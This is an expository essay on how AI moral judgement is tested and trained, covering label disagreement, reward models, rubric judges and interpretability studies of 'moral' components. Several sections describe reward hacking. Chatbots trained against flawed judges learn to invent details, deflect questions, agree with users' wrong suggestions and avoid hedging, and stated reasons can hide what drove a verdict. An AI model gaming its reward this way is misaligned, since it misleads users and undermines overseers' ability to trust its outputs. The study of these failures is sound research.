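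If moral realists are right, annotators' votes are evidence about the correct answer, just as radiologists' opinions are evidence about a lung. Suppose each annotator has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. A majority of five is then right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. This is an example of Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). But if a common prejudice reduces each annotator's chance to 40%, the majority of 101 is right only 2% of the time. In both cases, about 60% of the annotators give one answer and 40% the other, so we can't tell from the votes which group is right.

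So moral realism implies that there are correct verdicts for a model to reach, but it doesn't give the developer a way to check whether the model has reached them. Ethics has no equivalent of the pathologist's examination of a mole. The nearest thing is an argument, which might show that a verdict conflicts with other verdicts or rests on a false belief. People who reject realism can use the same arguments, so developers don't need to settle whether realism is true before testing a model. But an argument needs premises that the other side accepts, and Thomson's argument has not convinced everyone in more than fifty years.

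Image labels can be contested too. The pneumonia labels discussed earlier were mostly radiologists' opinions. Radiologists disagree about the state of a patient's lungs, but further tests or the course of the illness may show who was right. Other disputes are about the meaning of a word. Two people might agree on every fact about an animal that is half wolf and half dog, but disagree about whether to call it a dog. A developer can settle this by choosing a definition, and the choice matters little.

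Definitions also help with some normative labels. If a website's rules forbid posts that publish someone's home address, a tester can check whether a post does so. She can't check in the same way whether the post is wrong, because choosing a definition of "wrong" means taking a moral position. Using the rule shifts the moral question from the individual post to the rule, which people can at least read and object to.

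A test score can stand in for an explanation to the extent that somebody can show a label to be mistaken without simply appealing to more opinions. This is easy for "cat". It is possible for "wrong" in some cases, but not in many of the cases where people would want advice. The difference between image labels and moral judgements has exceptions, since "attractive" is a label for photographs with no better ground truth than "rude", and a tester can often verify a morally important claim such as "he broke his promise".

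### Grading the reasons as well as the verdict

Even if nobody can agree on the right verdict, testers might still agree on what a good answer should take into account. NormLens, an early attempt to test for this, compares a model's explanation with those of annotators who gave the same verdict. It uses three measures of how many words and phrases the explanations share, and the best model scored below 20 out of 100 on all of them. Such a low score is hard to interpret because a model could give an excellent reason in words that no annotator had used.

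More recent work examines the content of the reasons. Philosophers often say that a good moral judge needs sensitivity, the ability to notice what matters in a situation. In *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents* (2024), Graff argues that machines are unlikely to achieve full moral competence, but might manage in restricted areas of public morality where sensitivity matters less. Daniel Kilov and colleagues tested something close to sensitivity in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers, assessing whether each could pick out the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, connect them to reasons, reach a coherent judgement and notice missing information.

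On the short, tidy stories common in earlier research, the models generally did better than the non-philosophers. When the researchers hid the relevant features among irrelevant details, several models did significantly worse than people. A dataset like the Norm Bank doesn't test the ability to pick out the relevant facts, because whoever wrote "ignoring a phone call from my boss during working hours" had already decided which facts to mention.

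*MoReBench*, also from 2025, by Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues, contains 1,000 moral scenarios and more than 23,000 criteria that experts wrote for judging a model's reasoning. For a question about whether to report a colleague, a criterion might require the answer to consider what happens to the people the colleague has harmed. Two experts who disagree about reporting him could both accept that criterion. The criteria are still people's opinions, so a high score again measures agreement, but on considerations that people with opposite verdicts may share. Chiu and colleagues found that a model's results on mathematics, coding and science benchmarks did not predict how well it reasoned about the scenarios.

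Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, in *Nature* in 2026, distinguish moral performance, which is giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. A model may imitate moral reasoning from its training data, which they call the "facsimile problem". They recommend tests designed to detect such imitation, and standards that allow for reasonable disagreement between cultures. The violently mashed potatoes are a simple test case that could expose imitation, because "violently" usually accompanies wrongdoing but nobody here has done anything wrong.

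Well-written reasons can't establish competence in this sense, because a model's stated reasons may leave out what determined its answer, as the experiments with planted hints showed. A tester can check for competence by changing the case. If a model says that killing the bear was acceptable because it threatened a child, removing the child should change the verdict. A chatbot could fail this test even if it wrote well about the threat to the child. Delphi passes this particular test, although it never gives reasons.

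## Reward models: when other systems are trained to please an opaque judge

Delphi showed its verdicts to anyone who typed in a situation, but people who use a chatbot never see the scores that shaped its answers. These scores come from a reward model, a network that companies train to rate answers and then use to train the chatbot. A reward model is a normative classifier because a higher score means a better answer, and "better" covers helpfulness, honesty and the avoidance of harm all at once. Someone who asks a chatbot whether to report a colleague gets the kind of answer that the reward model scored highly.

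### From comparisons to a score

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, describe the usual procedure. Developers write guidelines, and crowdworkers follow them to choose the better of two answers to the same prompt. Engineers then fine-tune a language model on these choices, with a new last layer that outputs a single number. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two answers, the predicted probability that a person will prefer a is

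P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Scores of 1.2 and 0.4 differ by 0.8, and σ(0.8) = 1/(1 + 0.45) = 0.69. If the crowdworker chose a, the loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37, and gradient descent widens the gap between the scores a little. If she chose b, the loss is −ln 0.31 = 1.17, and gradient descent narrows the gap by a larger step.

Only the difference between two scores matters, so 101.2 and 100.4 also give 69%. The scale therefore has no natural zero above which an answer is acceptable. When Christian and colleagues ran ten public reward models on one-word answers to the same question, the average score was about −30 for one model and about 17 for another.

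The formula also can't distinguish mild preferences from deep disagreement. If answer a wins 69% of comparisons, everybody may find it slightly better and sometimes pick b by mistake, or 69% of people may like a while the other 31% find it offensive. Training would fit the same gap of 0.8 in both cases.

### What a search does to a judge

When a moderator consults a classifier about a post, a mistake affects that post. A reward model's mistakes spread further because it is used to find high-scoring answers. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Either way, an answer that the reward model overrates can beat a better one.

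A hypothetical judge shows how quickly this can happen. It scores ordinary answers at their true quality, which has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. But one answer in a thousand contains a trick, such as a made-up quotation, and scores 10 although its true quality is −3.

| Answers to choose from | Chance that a trick wins | Average score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
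|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 7.5 | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10.0 | −3.0 |

Picking the answer that a reward model scores highest out of a hundred improves true quality, but picking from a thousand gives worse answers than not selecting at all, even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking.

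An engineer who tested this judge on 1,000 typical answers would have a 37% chance of finding no mistake. If she could read the judge's rule, she might notice, before anyone trains a chatbot with it, that it rewards made-up quotations. Because the judge is opaque, she has to rely on samples, and the answers that will cause trouble are rare in them but become common after training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a reward model can fit the observed preferences well and still fail once it becomes the training target.

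### True quality rises, then falls

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. Asking people to rate enough answers would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and treated its scores as the true, or "gold", measure of quality. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and checked the results with the large one.

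The small judge's score kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell. To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far optimisation had moved the language model's answers from its original ones. Their measure, d, is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in gold score was

R(d) = d(α − βd)

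The constants α and β depend on the judge. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers fitted this curve using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then used it to correctly predict the results for 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, d(α − β log d).

Ordinary random error doesn't explain the fall. If the small judge's score were the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, true quality would keep rising at half the rate of the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that the errors must have another form. The trick answers in the table are one possible source, since they produce rare but very large errors.

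Larger judges and more comparisons gave better results. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives a theoretical argument for how much the extra comparisons help. It starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the best of m answers is on average at most s√(2 ln m) above the mean. The achievable gain therefore grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of M, however well the judge is trained. Raising this limit by about 40% requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 300,000 to 90 billion.

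Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, smaller judges of up to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted the peak gains very well, even after they added enough noise to change a third of the labels. For the smallest judge, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, so the formula's exact form is less certain than the slow growth of the gains. They have not yet tested the result with human preferences, or by training a chatbot instead of choosing among its answers.

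Some developers skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work that found the same rise and fall with these methods. Training this way also leaves no separate judge to inspect.

### Length, agreement and hedging

Researchers have mostly inspected reward models from outside, by changing an answer and watching the score. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public models, including the one then at the top of a leading benchmark. They wrote a short correct answer, a long correct answer and an incorrect answer to each of a set of school mathematics problems. An older model often preferred the long correct answer to the incorrect one, but did no better than chance when the correct answer was short. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference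 for length, sometimes made the opposite error, preferring a short incorrect answer to a long correct one.

All five models also penalised hedging. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think", the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. Training on such scores rewards a chatbot for sounding more certain than it should. The reward models also tended to side with the user. On questions a model could answer correctly by itself, it agreed with a user's wrong suggestion in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

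Fein and colleagues reduced some of these faults by changing the network's activations. They found the direction that separated long answers from short ones, or hedged answers from direct ones, and removed it. This made the scores fairer with little loss of accuracy elsewhere. The method did not work for agreement with the user, because removing the direction for agreement also made the models less likely to agree with users who were right.

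These tests work because arithmetic has right answers. The researchers could lengthen an answer while keeping it correct, so any change in preference was a fault in the reward model. They acknowledge that the trade-off is harder to measure for open-ended answers. Suppose a father writes that he was right to read his daughter's diary, and a reward model prefers the answer that agrees with him. Whether this is flattery or good judgement depends on whether he was right.

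Correcting one fault can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes work in which a chatbot that learned to exploit a reward model's preference for long answers also became more agreeable, and vice versa. It adds that the preference for longer answers is partly justified, because they often contain more information. In the experiments of *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), chatbots learned to invent specific details under one reward model and to deflect questions under another. According to another model's ratings, penalising length and combining reward models from different families both made the answers worse than leaving the reward model unchanged. Frequent, mild checks at random moments worked better than rare, severe ones.

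### The greatest thing ever

In a more exhaustive test, Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and used each model to score every token in its vocabulary as the answer. Models built on Meta's Llama had about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Google's Gemma had about 256,000.

One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to forms of "love" and its lowest mostly to violent words and slurs. It also rated "sonder" highly, a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own. A Llama-based model from the same developer gave its highest score to "freedom". Many of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code, but "homosexuals" received the second-lowest score.

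Christian and colleagues suspect that terms for groups of people are unusually common in answers that crowdworkers rejected. If so, the word itself became a shortcut for "harmful answer", much as "violently" did in Delphi. An ordinary accuracy test might never reveal this, since it covers only the pairs of answers that somebody happened to include. The exhaustive search tested every one-word answer but nothing longer, and a word can be fine in one context and offensive in another.

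They also compared the models' rankings with those from a website where more than 12,000 people had ranked things, people and concepts in pairs. The average rank correlation between people and models was 0.29, which means they put about 65 pairs out of 100 in the same order, compared with 50 for random guessing. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78. Out of some 7,500 items, people ranked "Universe" first, while the models ranked it 320th on average. People ranked "Black people" at about 200, and the models ranked it at about 6,600. The website's users don't represent the public, and they saw pictures, so part of the difference may come from the comparison itself. But the models' rankings also differed from one another. The top item was "Unconditional love" for five models, "Sports bra" for one and the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* for another.

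The contrast between love and freedom came from the language models on which the reward models were built, not from crowdworkers. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used lists of words that psychologists had sorted into agency (success, ability, freedom) and communion (love, family, friendship). They asked for the greatest thing ever in 27 wordings and for the worst in another 27. When the question was positive, Llama-based reward models tended to rank agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for the negative questions. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models, before any training on preferences.

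They then trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same comparisons and settings for both. The gap narrowed during training, and about 100,000 comparisons removed most of it. A pair of models from another group still had a large gap after more than 630,000, possibly because that group used a method designed to preserve the original model's abilities. Comparisons of everyday answers probably contain little information about whether freedom matters more than love, so the model's preference between them depends on its starting weights, as its behaviour does wherever the data don't determine it. A developer who picks Llama for its speed may also be picking a moral outlook, and nothing in the preference data would reveal it.

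### Writing the standard down

If nobody can read a model's standard from its weights, developers can write a standard first and train the model to follow it. In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, in which a short list of principles in plain English guides the training. A language model compares two answers using a principle, such as preferring the less harmful one, and its choices replace those of crowdworkers. Anyone can read the principles and object to them. But a neural network still decides which answer is less harmful, and nobody can tell from the principle how it decides.

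A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for one particular prompt, each with a weight, and a judge model decides which of them an answer meets. When every criterion describes something desirable, the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to tell a friend about a rumour that the friend's husband is having an affair. A rubric might give 3 points for considering the friend's interest in knowing, 3 for noting that the rumour may be false, and 4 for advising her to speak to the husband first and explaining why. An answer that covers the first two points and gives the advice without a reason should get 6 of the 10 points. A lenient judge that gives full credit for meeting half of the last criterion awards all 10. A chatbot trained on that judge's scores gets no extra reward for explaining its advice.

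Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found that training exploits this kind of leniency. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong judge, and checked the judges against a panel of three of the most capable models then available, from different companies. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the judge had newly marked as satisfied and counted how many all three panel models rejected.

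| Judge used in training | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (GPT-4o-mini) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong (GPT-OSS-120B) | between 15% and 21%, no upward trend | between 19% and 28%, no upward trend |

On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained by the weak judge improved for 200 steps and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the judge's scores kept rising. So Gao's curve still appears when the judge works from a written standard.

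The judges wrongly gave credit in 53,447 cases. They accepted part of a requirement as the whole, credited the answer with something it didn't contain, or accepted a related topic in place of the exact claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions for both. The judges also wrote an explanation for every decision. These explanations helped the researchers sort the mistakes but did not prevent them, and an explanation may leave out what determined the verdict.

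Even when a judge applies the rubric well, training can make answers worse if the rubric is incomplete. Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model trained by the strong medical judge with the original model. Given the rubric, the panel's models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics gave about 90% of their weight to including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% to being correct or leaving something out. It is much easier to list what a good answer mentions than all the ways an answer can mislead. The researchers caution that they have shown only a correlation, not a cause, and their panel consists of models that may share the judges' blind spots.

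These rubrics cover medicine and science, but a moral rubric would probably have the same weakness. It could require an answer to mention the friend's feelings, the husband's privacy and the risk of a false accusation. A chatbot could learn to mention all three every time and still give cruel advice.

Readable standards still have an advantage. Because the criteria were in plain language, Mahmoud and colleagues could count how much of the weight rewarded a response merely for including something, and a developer who sees that figure knows what to change. An ordinary reward model gives her only a single score, with no separate criteria to count. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) proposes tracing such scores to a few readable features, but that depends on the autoencoder having found the features that matter. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) suggests leaving out a random selection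 of criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot can't settle on a template that satisfies them all. This remedy, too, works only because the criteria are separate. The judge's decisions on individual criteria remain opaque, which is why *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the judge's reliability as a primary concern.

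### When the target is an image classifier

This problem may have little to do with moral content, since it also arises with images. Gao and colleagues mention discriminators alongside reward models as targets that people can over-optimise. A discriminator is a network that distinguishes real pictures from generated ones, and engineers use it to train image generators. The pictures of static that a network confidently labelled as objects also came from a search for high scores. If a company trained an image generator to get the highest possible score from a fixed cat classifier, it would probably get pictures that hardly look like cats. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar behaviour in models that answer questions about images. Some learned to get a bonus for visual evidence by naming objects without connecting them to the picture.

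The objection is largely right. A cat classifier has the same weights and is equally opaque whether it sorts a photo album or serves as a training target, but only as a training target will it receive the inputs it gets most badly wrong. Much of the extra harm from opacity in reward models therefore comes from how people use them. The rubrics also show that training can exploit a target that isn't opaque.

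The two cases still differ in how people discover the problem. Anyone who looks at a dozen of the generator's pictures will see that they aren't cats. In mathematics and programming, a checker can compare the result with a known answer or run the code, and *Rubric Dropout* notes that reinforcement learning works well in such fields. But to measure over-optimisation in general conversation, Gao and colleagues, Aouad and colleagues, and Mahmoud and colleagues all had to use other models as the standard of quality. A developer who suspects that her chatbot's moral advice has got worse while its scores went up would also need a better judge than the one she trained it with, and people who disagree about the advice may also disagree about which judge is better.

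## What has been found inside language models that judge conduct

A developer can look inside a model that judges conduct even if she has no better judge to compare it with. Given the unfinished sentence "Stealing medicine for a dying child is morally", a language model may assign more probability to "justified" than to "wrong". She can copy and remove activations to find out which parts of the network make "justified" the more likely answer. She would also like to know whether those parts have anything to do with morality.

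This is hard to establish because a component could be responding to any of several properties of the sentence. The sentence is about a moral matter, calls for a judgement of somebody's conduct, and ends in the word "morally". The table shows how three imaginary components would respond to four unfinished sentences.

| Unfinished sentence | Component for moral content | Component for judging any conduct | Component for the word "morally" |
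|---|---|---|---|
| Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally | active | active | active |
| The weather in Paris during summer is typically | inactive | inactive | inactive |
| Mocking a crying child at the playground is | active | active | inactive |
| Avoiding the host when you arrive at a party is morally | inactive | active | active |

A researcher can't tell the components apart by comparing only the sentence about mocking that ends in "morally" with the sentence about the weather. Removing the word "morally", or replacing the cruelty with bad manners, would distinguish them.

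### Earlier searches for moral components

Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, review how earlier researchers decided that a component was moral. In 2025 Sigurd Schacht and Carsten Lanquillon called neurons moral if their activation differed between moral and immoral statements, with neutral statements as the control. A neuron that responds to anything bad, including a rude remark or a badly trimmed hedge, could pass that test. In 2026 Lingyu Li and colleagues called SAE features moral if they correlated with the moral labels of a collection of texts. Texts about right and wrong probably contain more words like "wrong" and "morally", so a feature that responds to this vocabulary could also correlate with the labels.

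The most thorough of the earlier studies used a better control. Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, examined 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They started from moral foundations theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For each foundation, they averaged a model's hidden states over roughly 200 short scenarios and subtracted the average for a contrasting set. In some comparisons, the contrasting set consisted of breaches of mere convention:

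direction for care = average hidden state (care) − average hidden state (convention)

They then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In all seven models not yet trained as assistants, posts about each foundation tended to lie further along its direction than the baseline did. The difference was sometimes small. The AUC was above 0.55 in every case, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Later training changed this pattern differently in each family of models. For example, it strengthened the separation for care in one Llama model and weakened it for all five foundations in one Qwen model.

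Adding a foundation's direction to the hidden state also changed the models' answers to a questionnaire about that foundation. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the change was roughly proportional to the amount added. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models have a structured moral geometry and don't merely mimic moral language.

The control makes it less likely that the directions mark misconduct of every kind. The questionnaire results are weaker evidence that the directions are specifically moral, because adding them also shifted the models' answers about political ideology and general values. To show that a direction is specific to morality, one would have to check that adding it does not change judgements of manners or evidence.

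Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, trained six probes, one for each moral foundation, including liberty. The average cosine between their directions was 0.26, an angle of about 75°, so the directions overlap but don't merge into a single moral detector. They overlapped more than the directions for a matched set of non-moral concepts. This suggests that the models represent moral concerns as related, but probes alone can't show whether a verdict depends on these representations.

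### Phrases that differ in one respect

Liga and colleagues investigated which components a model's verdicts on conduct depend on, and whether its verdicts on other matters depend on them equally. They studied seven open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, each before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The resulting 14 models had 1 to 14 billion parameters.

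The researchers began with a standard search, using 73 pairs of moral phrases that ended in "is morally" and 32 neutral pairs with endings such as "is typically". For each attention head, a component that brings information from earlier words to the current one, they copied its output on one phrase of a pair into the model's run on the other and measured how much the answer changed. In one Llama model, 442 of the 512 heads had a significantly larger effect on the moral pairs than on the neutral ones.

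On average, the heads of this model had 2.25 times as much effect on moral pairs as on neutral ones. The ratio was only 1.03 when the researchers instead compared the moral pairs with 81 pairs about other norms that had the same ending and answer words. The original difference therefore came from the ending, the answer words or the fact that the neutral pairs didn't involve anyone's conduct, and not from moral content. So it would be a mistake to conclude that 86% of the heads are moral.

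The researchers kept the ten heads in each model that had shown the largest differences in the original search. To find out what these heads respond to, they wrote new pairs in which the two versions differ by only one to three tokens.

| Standard | Better version | Change in the worse version | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Comforting a crying child at the playground | "Mocking" for "Comforting" | 80 |
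| Prudence | Inspecting the tent before the first camping trip | "Forgetting" for "Inspecting" | 37 |
| Etiquette | Greeting the host when you arrive at a party | "Avoiding" for "Greeting" | 22 |
| Aesthetics | Trimming the hedges in front of a historic mansion | "Hacking" for "Trimming" | 24 |
| Evidence | Verifying a surprising statistic before citing it | "Trusting" for "Verifying" | 24 |
| None (descriptive) | The harvest after a season of steady rain | "severe drought" for "steady rain" | 40 |

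Five annotators, who did not know the intended categories, chose the better version in each pair and rated from 0 to 3 how much the difference concerned each standard. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four annotators chose the intended version and at least four recognised the intended class of standard (moral, another norm or none). Of 242 rated pairs, 227 passed. The moral pairs had an average moral rating of 2.8, compared with 0.2 for the pairs about other norms.

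Each prompt began with two fixed sentences, one calling a sunny day good and the other calling a flat tyre bad, so that the model would continue with a word of praise or blame. Each phrase was tested both with "is morally" after it and with "is" alone. The score S was the total probability of 14 approving words minus that of 14 disapproving ones. The model's preference on a pair was the difference in S between the two versions.

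To compare the heads fairly across kinds of pair, the researchers divided each head's effect e by the effects of all the heads on the same pair:

share of head h = |eₕ| / Σ |eⱼ|, summed over all heads j

Suppose the ten located heads account for 0.6 of a total effect of 3.0 on a moral pair, and 0.3 of a total effect of 1.5 on an etiquette pair. Their effect is twice as large on the moral pair, but their share of the total is 20% on both, so the ratio of the shares is 1. Heads specialised for morality would have a ratio well above 1.

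### The same heads for manners and morals

Before running the models on the new pairs, Liga and colleagues wrote down how they would interpret each possible result. A ratio whose whole confidence interval lay between 0.8 and 1.25 would mean no meaningful preference for moral content. With "morally" in the prompt, the ratio was 1.00 (interval 0.92 to 1.07). Without it, the ratio was 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96), so the heads carried a slightly smaller share on moral pairs than on pairs about prudence, manners, taste or evidence.

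Even without the word "morally" in the prompt, the heads carried four to five times the share that ten randomly chosen heads did, so they were not responding only to that word either.

Without the two opening sentences, the phrase and "is morally" produced a slight preference for moral pairs, with a ratio of 1.12. When "socially" replaced "morally", the ratio was 1.08, so most of the preference doesn't depend on a moral word.

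The original search may have picked the wrong heads, so the researchers chose ten new ones using half of the new moral pairs and tested them on the other half. The ratio there was 1.04 with "morally" and 0.99 without it. They also chose heads using pairs about other norms. This control matters because heads picked for doing well on one set of phrases tend to favour similar phrases. Neither selection revealed a group of heads more specialised for morality than other groups were for other norms.

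The heads may not be specific to conduct. Their share was about a fifth larger for the other norms than for descriptive phrases, but those phrases were all about things, such as a harvest or the taste of strawberries. The researchers added 58 pairs in which something good or bad happens to a person and nobody has done anything wrong, such as winning or losing a raffle at a village fair. Without the word "morally", the heads had the same share on these pairs as on the pairs about norms. With it, their share on these pairs was about halfway between their shares for norms and for things. Language models rather than people checked the 58 pairs, so this result is less secure than the main one.

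The models also depend on these heads. Replacing their output with its average removed a median of 23% of the preference on moral pairs with the word "morally" and 18% without it. On pairs about other norms, the figures were 28% and 21%. Replacing the output of ten random heads in the same way removed about 1%.

A further test used 400 one-sentence scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, half acceptable and half unacceptable, which the researchers had not written themselves. Removing the heads reduced the difference in score between the two halves by 37 to 39%, depending on the prompt, compared with 1 to 3% for random heads. The models' ability to rank the scenarios declined much less, with the median AUC falling from 0.90 to 0.86 for one prompt and by similar amounts for the others. Without these heads, a model still usually scores an acceptable act above an unacceptable one, but by a smaller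 margin. The test shows that the heads matter for moral verdicts, but because all the scenarios are moral, it can't show whether they matter more for those than for other verdicts.

An equal share doesn't prove that the heads always do the same thing, since a single head could use different information for cruelty and for bad manners. Another experiment makes that possibility less likely. The researchers calculated the average difference in hidden state between the acceptable and unacceptable phrases in the pairs, then added it to the hidden state for other phrases. In all 14 models, this raised the evaluation of moral, other normative and descriptive phrases. A developer who shifted a chatbot's hidden state in this direction to make it less severe about people's morals would probably also make it more lenient about bad manners and weak evidence.

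### Features for a word

Results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show more directly how a cue word can pass for moral content. Liga and colleagues used 14 SAEs covering seven of the models. They compared moral with neutral prompts and found between 37 and 222 features in each SAE that seemed to be moral. Then, in one Llama model, they swapped the endings of the prompts and measured the average activation of these features.

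| Subject of the phrase | Ending in "morally" | Ending in "typically" or similar |
|---|---|---|
| Moral | 0.150 | 0.007 |
| Neutral | 0.096 | 0.001 |

Putting "morally" after a neutral phrase raised the features' activation almost a hundredfold, and removing it from a moral phrase reduced their activation to almost nothing. In the researchers' prompts, the word "morally" predicted which phrases were moral, so the search picked out features that responded to the word rather than to morality. The pneumonia network relied on a similar shortcut when it learned to recognise the hospital.

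The new pairs confirmed this in all 14 SAEs. When the prompt ended in "morally", the features' activation on descriptive phrases was 70 to 99% of their activation on moral ones. Removing the word reduced their activation on moral phrases to 1 to 33% of its previous level. The features responded about four fifths as strongly to "ethically" as to "morally", and half as strongly to "socially". When the sentence opened with "Morally speaking" and ended in "is", they were hardly more active than with no cue.

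An auditor who used these features to monitor a chatbot for moral judgements would get an alarm for "The harvest after a season of steady rain is morally". She would probably miss a sentence about mocking a child if it didn't contain the word "morally".

Comparing moral pairs with pairs about other norms that also ended in "is morally" produced smaller sets of features. In 11 of the 14 SAEs, these features did respond mainly to moral content on the new pairs. But removing them had almost no measurable effect on the verdicts.

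The SAEs reconstructed each hidden state fairly well but missed most of what changed between the two versions of a pair. With "morally" in the prompt, 13 of the 14 SAEs reproduced that change less accurately than a prediction of no change would have. A model may therefore have moral features that these SAEs did not find.

### Information about the standard

Although the heads treat all the standards alike, the models contain information about which standard applies. The researchers gave the models five example sentences, then had them complete phrases such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is a matter of". Among words for the five standards, the models gave the highest probability to the annotators' choice 81 to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

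The information is present even when the prompt doesn't ask for it. When the prompt did not include the word "morally", a simple classifier could identify the standard with 83% accuracy from the output of the ten located heads. It did equally well with ten randomly chosen heads, although these contribute far less to the verdict.

To test whether the verdict depends on this information, Liga and colleagues used the Jacobian lens, which links hidden states to the words a model is ready to produce. In the eight models with up to about 3 billion parameters, they found the direction for moral words and either removed it or swapped it for the direction of another standard. In seven of the eight, this weakened the preference on moral pairs by 2 to 11% and affected the other pairs less or not at all. A preference of 0.60 for comforting the child over mocking him, for example, would still be between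 0.53 and 0.59.

Removing a few hundred neurons that responded differently to moral pairs had a similar effect, 5 to 9%, in four of the Llama models. To test whether these neurons respond to the moral standard or just to the subjects that moral phrases tend to be about, the researchers wrote matched phrases, such as "driving off without fastening your child's seatbelt" and "driving off without fastening your own". The danger is the same, but only the first is mainly a moral matter. Removing the neurons affected both phrases about equally, so the neurons seem to respond more to the situation than to who gets hurt.

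The models do distinguish the twins in other ways. When asked what each phrase was a matter of, they typically gave more probability to the moral words for the moral twin in 84% of cases. In 11 of 28 combinations of model and prompt, their preference for the better version was also clearly stronger when someone else would suffer the harm, and in none was it clearly weaker. Most people would agree that endangering a child is worse than endangering oneself, and this difference is one of the few places where the models' verdicts reflect something distinctively moral. But no component the researchers identified explains more than a little of it.

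### Verdicts that nearly everyone shares

These findings come from short English phrases and fairly small models. The instruction-tuned models received plain text rather than a conversation, so the results describe how they complete a sentence, not how they would advise someone. The results also depend on how a model gives its verdict. When models had to choose between the two versions by answering "A" or "B", removing the ten heads did more damage than removing any of the random sets of heads in only six of the 14 models for moral pairs, and in seven for other norms.

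The study's pairs leave out the cases that people argue about. At least four of five annotators had to agree on the better version, and a pair counted for a model only if the model preferred the same version by at least 0.02. The study therefore describes how models reach verdicts that nearly everyone shares. Other parts of the network may matter more when a model makes a mistake, as Delphi did about the violently mashed potatoes, or when people disagree.

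Even for a shared verdict, the measurements reveal little about why the model reached it. The shares reflect the size of each head's effect but not its direction. Two models could therefore rely on the same heads to the same extent and still give opposite verdicts on stealing the medicine, like two copies of Guarini's network trained with opposite labels on abortion. Liga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't currently tell exactly what a head computes.

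Someone who asks why the theft is "justified" wants to know whether the child's life outweighed the pharmacist's loss, and whether the answer would change if the thief could have paid. She can test the second by adding to the sentence that he had the money and running the model again. She couldn't learn either from a list of the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer.

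## Whether a moral verdict needs reasons

Suppose a developer had shown that her model's verdicts on cases like the stolen medicine were nearly always right. She would no longer need to look inside the network for mistakes. But the model would still output only one word, "justified", and a father thinking of stealing the medicine, or the pharmacist who would lose it, may want to know why. Philosophers disagree about whether these people are missing anything important, and about who would have to supply it.

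### Taking a verdict on trust

In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Alison Hills described Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but has begun to wonder whether it is wrong. She asks a friend whom she knows to be reliable. The friend tells her that it is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking any further. Hills's objection to settling the question this way runs roughly as follows:

1. To act well, a person must do the right thing for the reasons that make it right.
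2. She can do that only if she understands why it is right.
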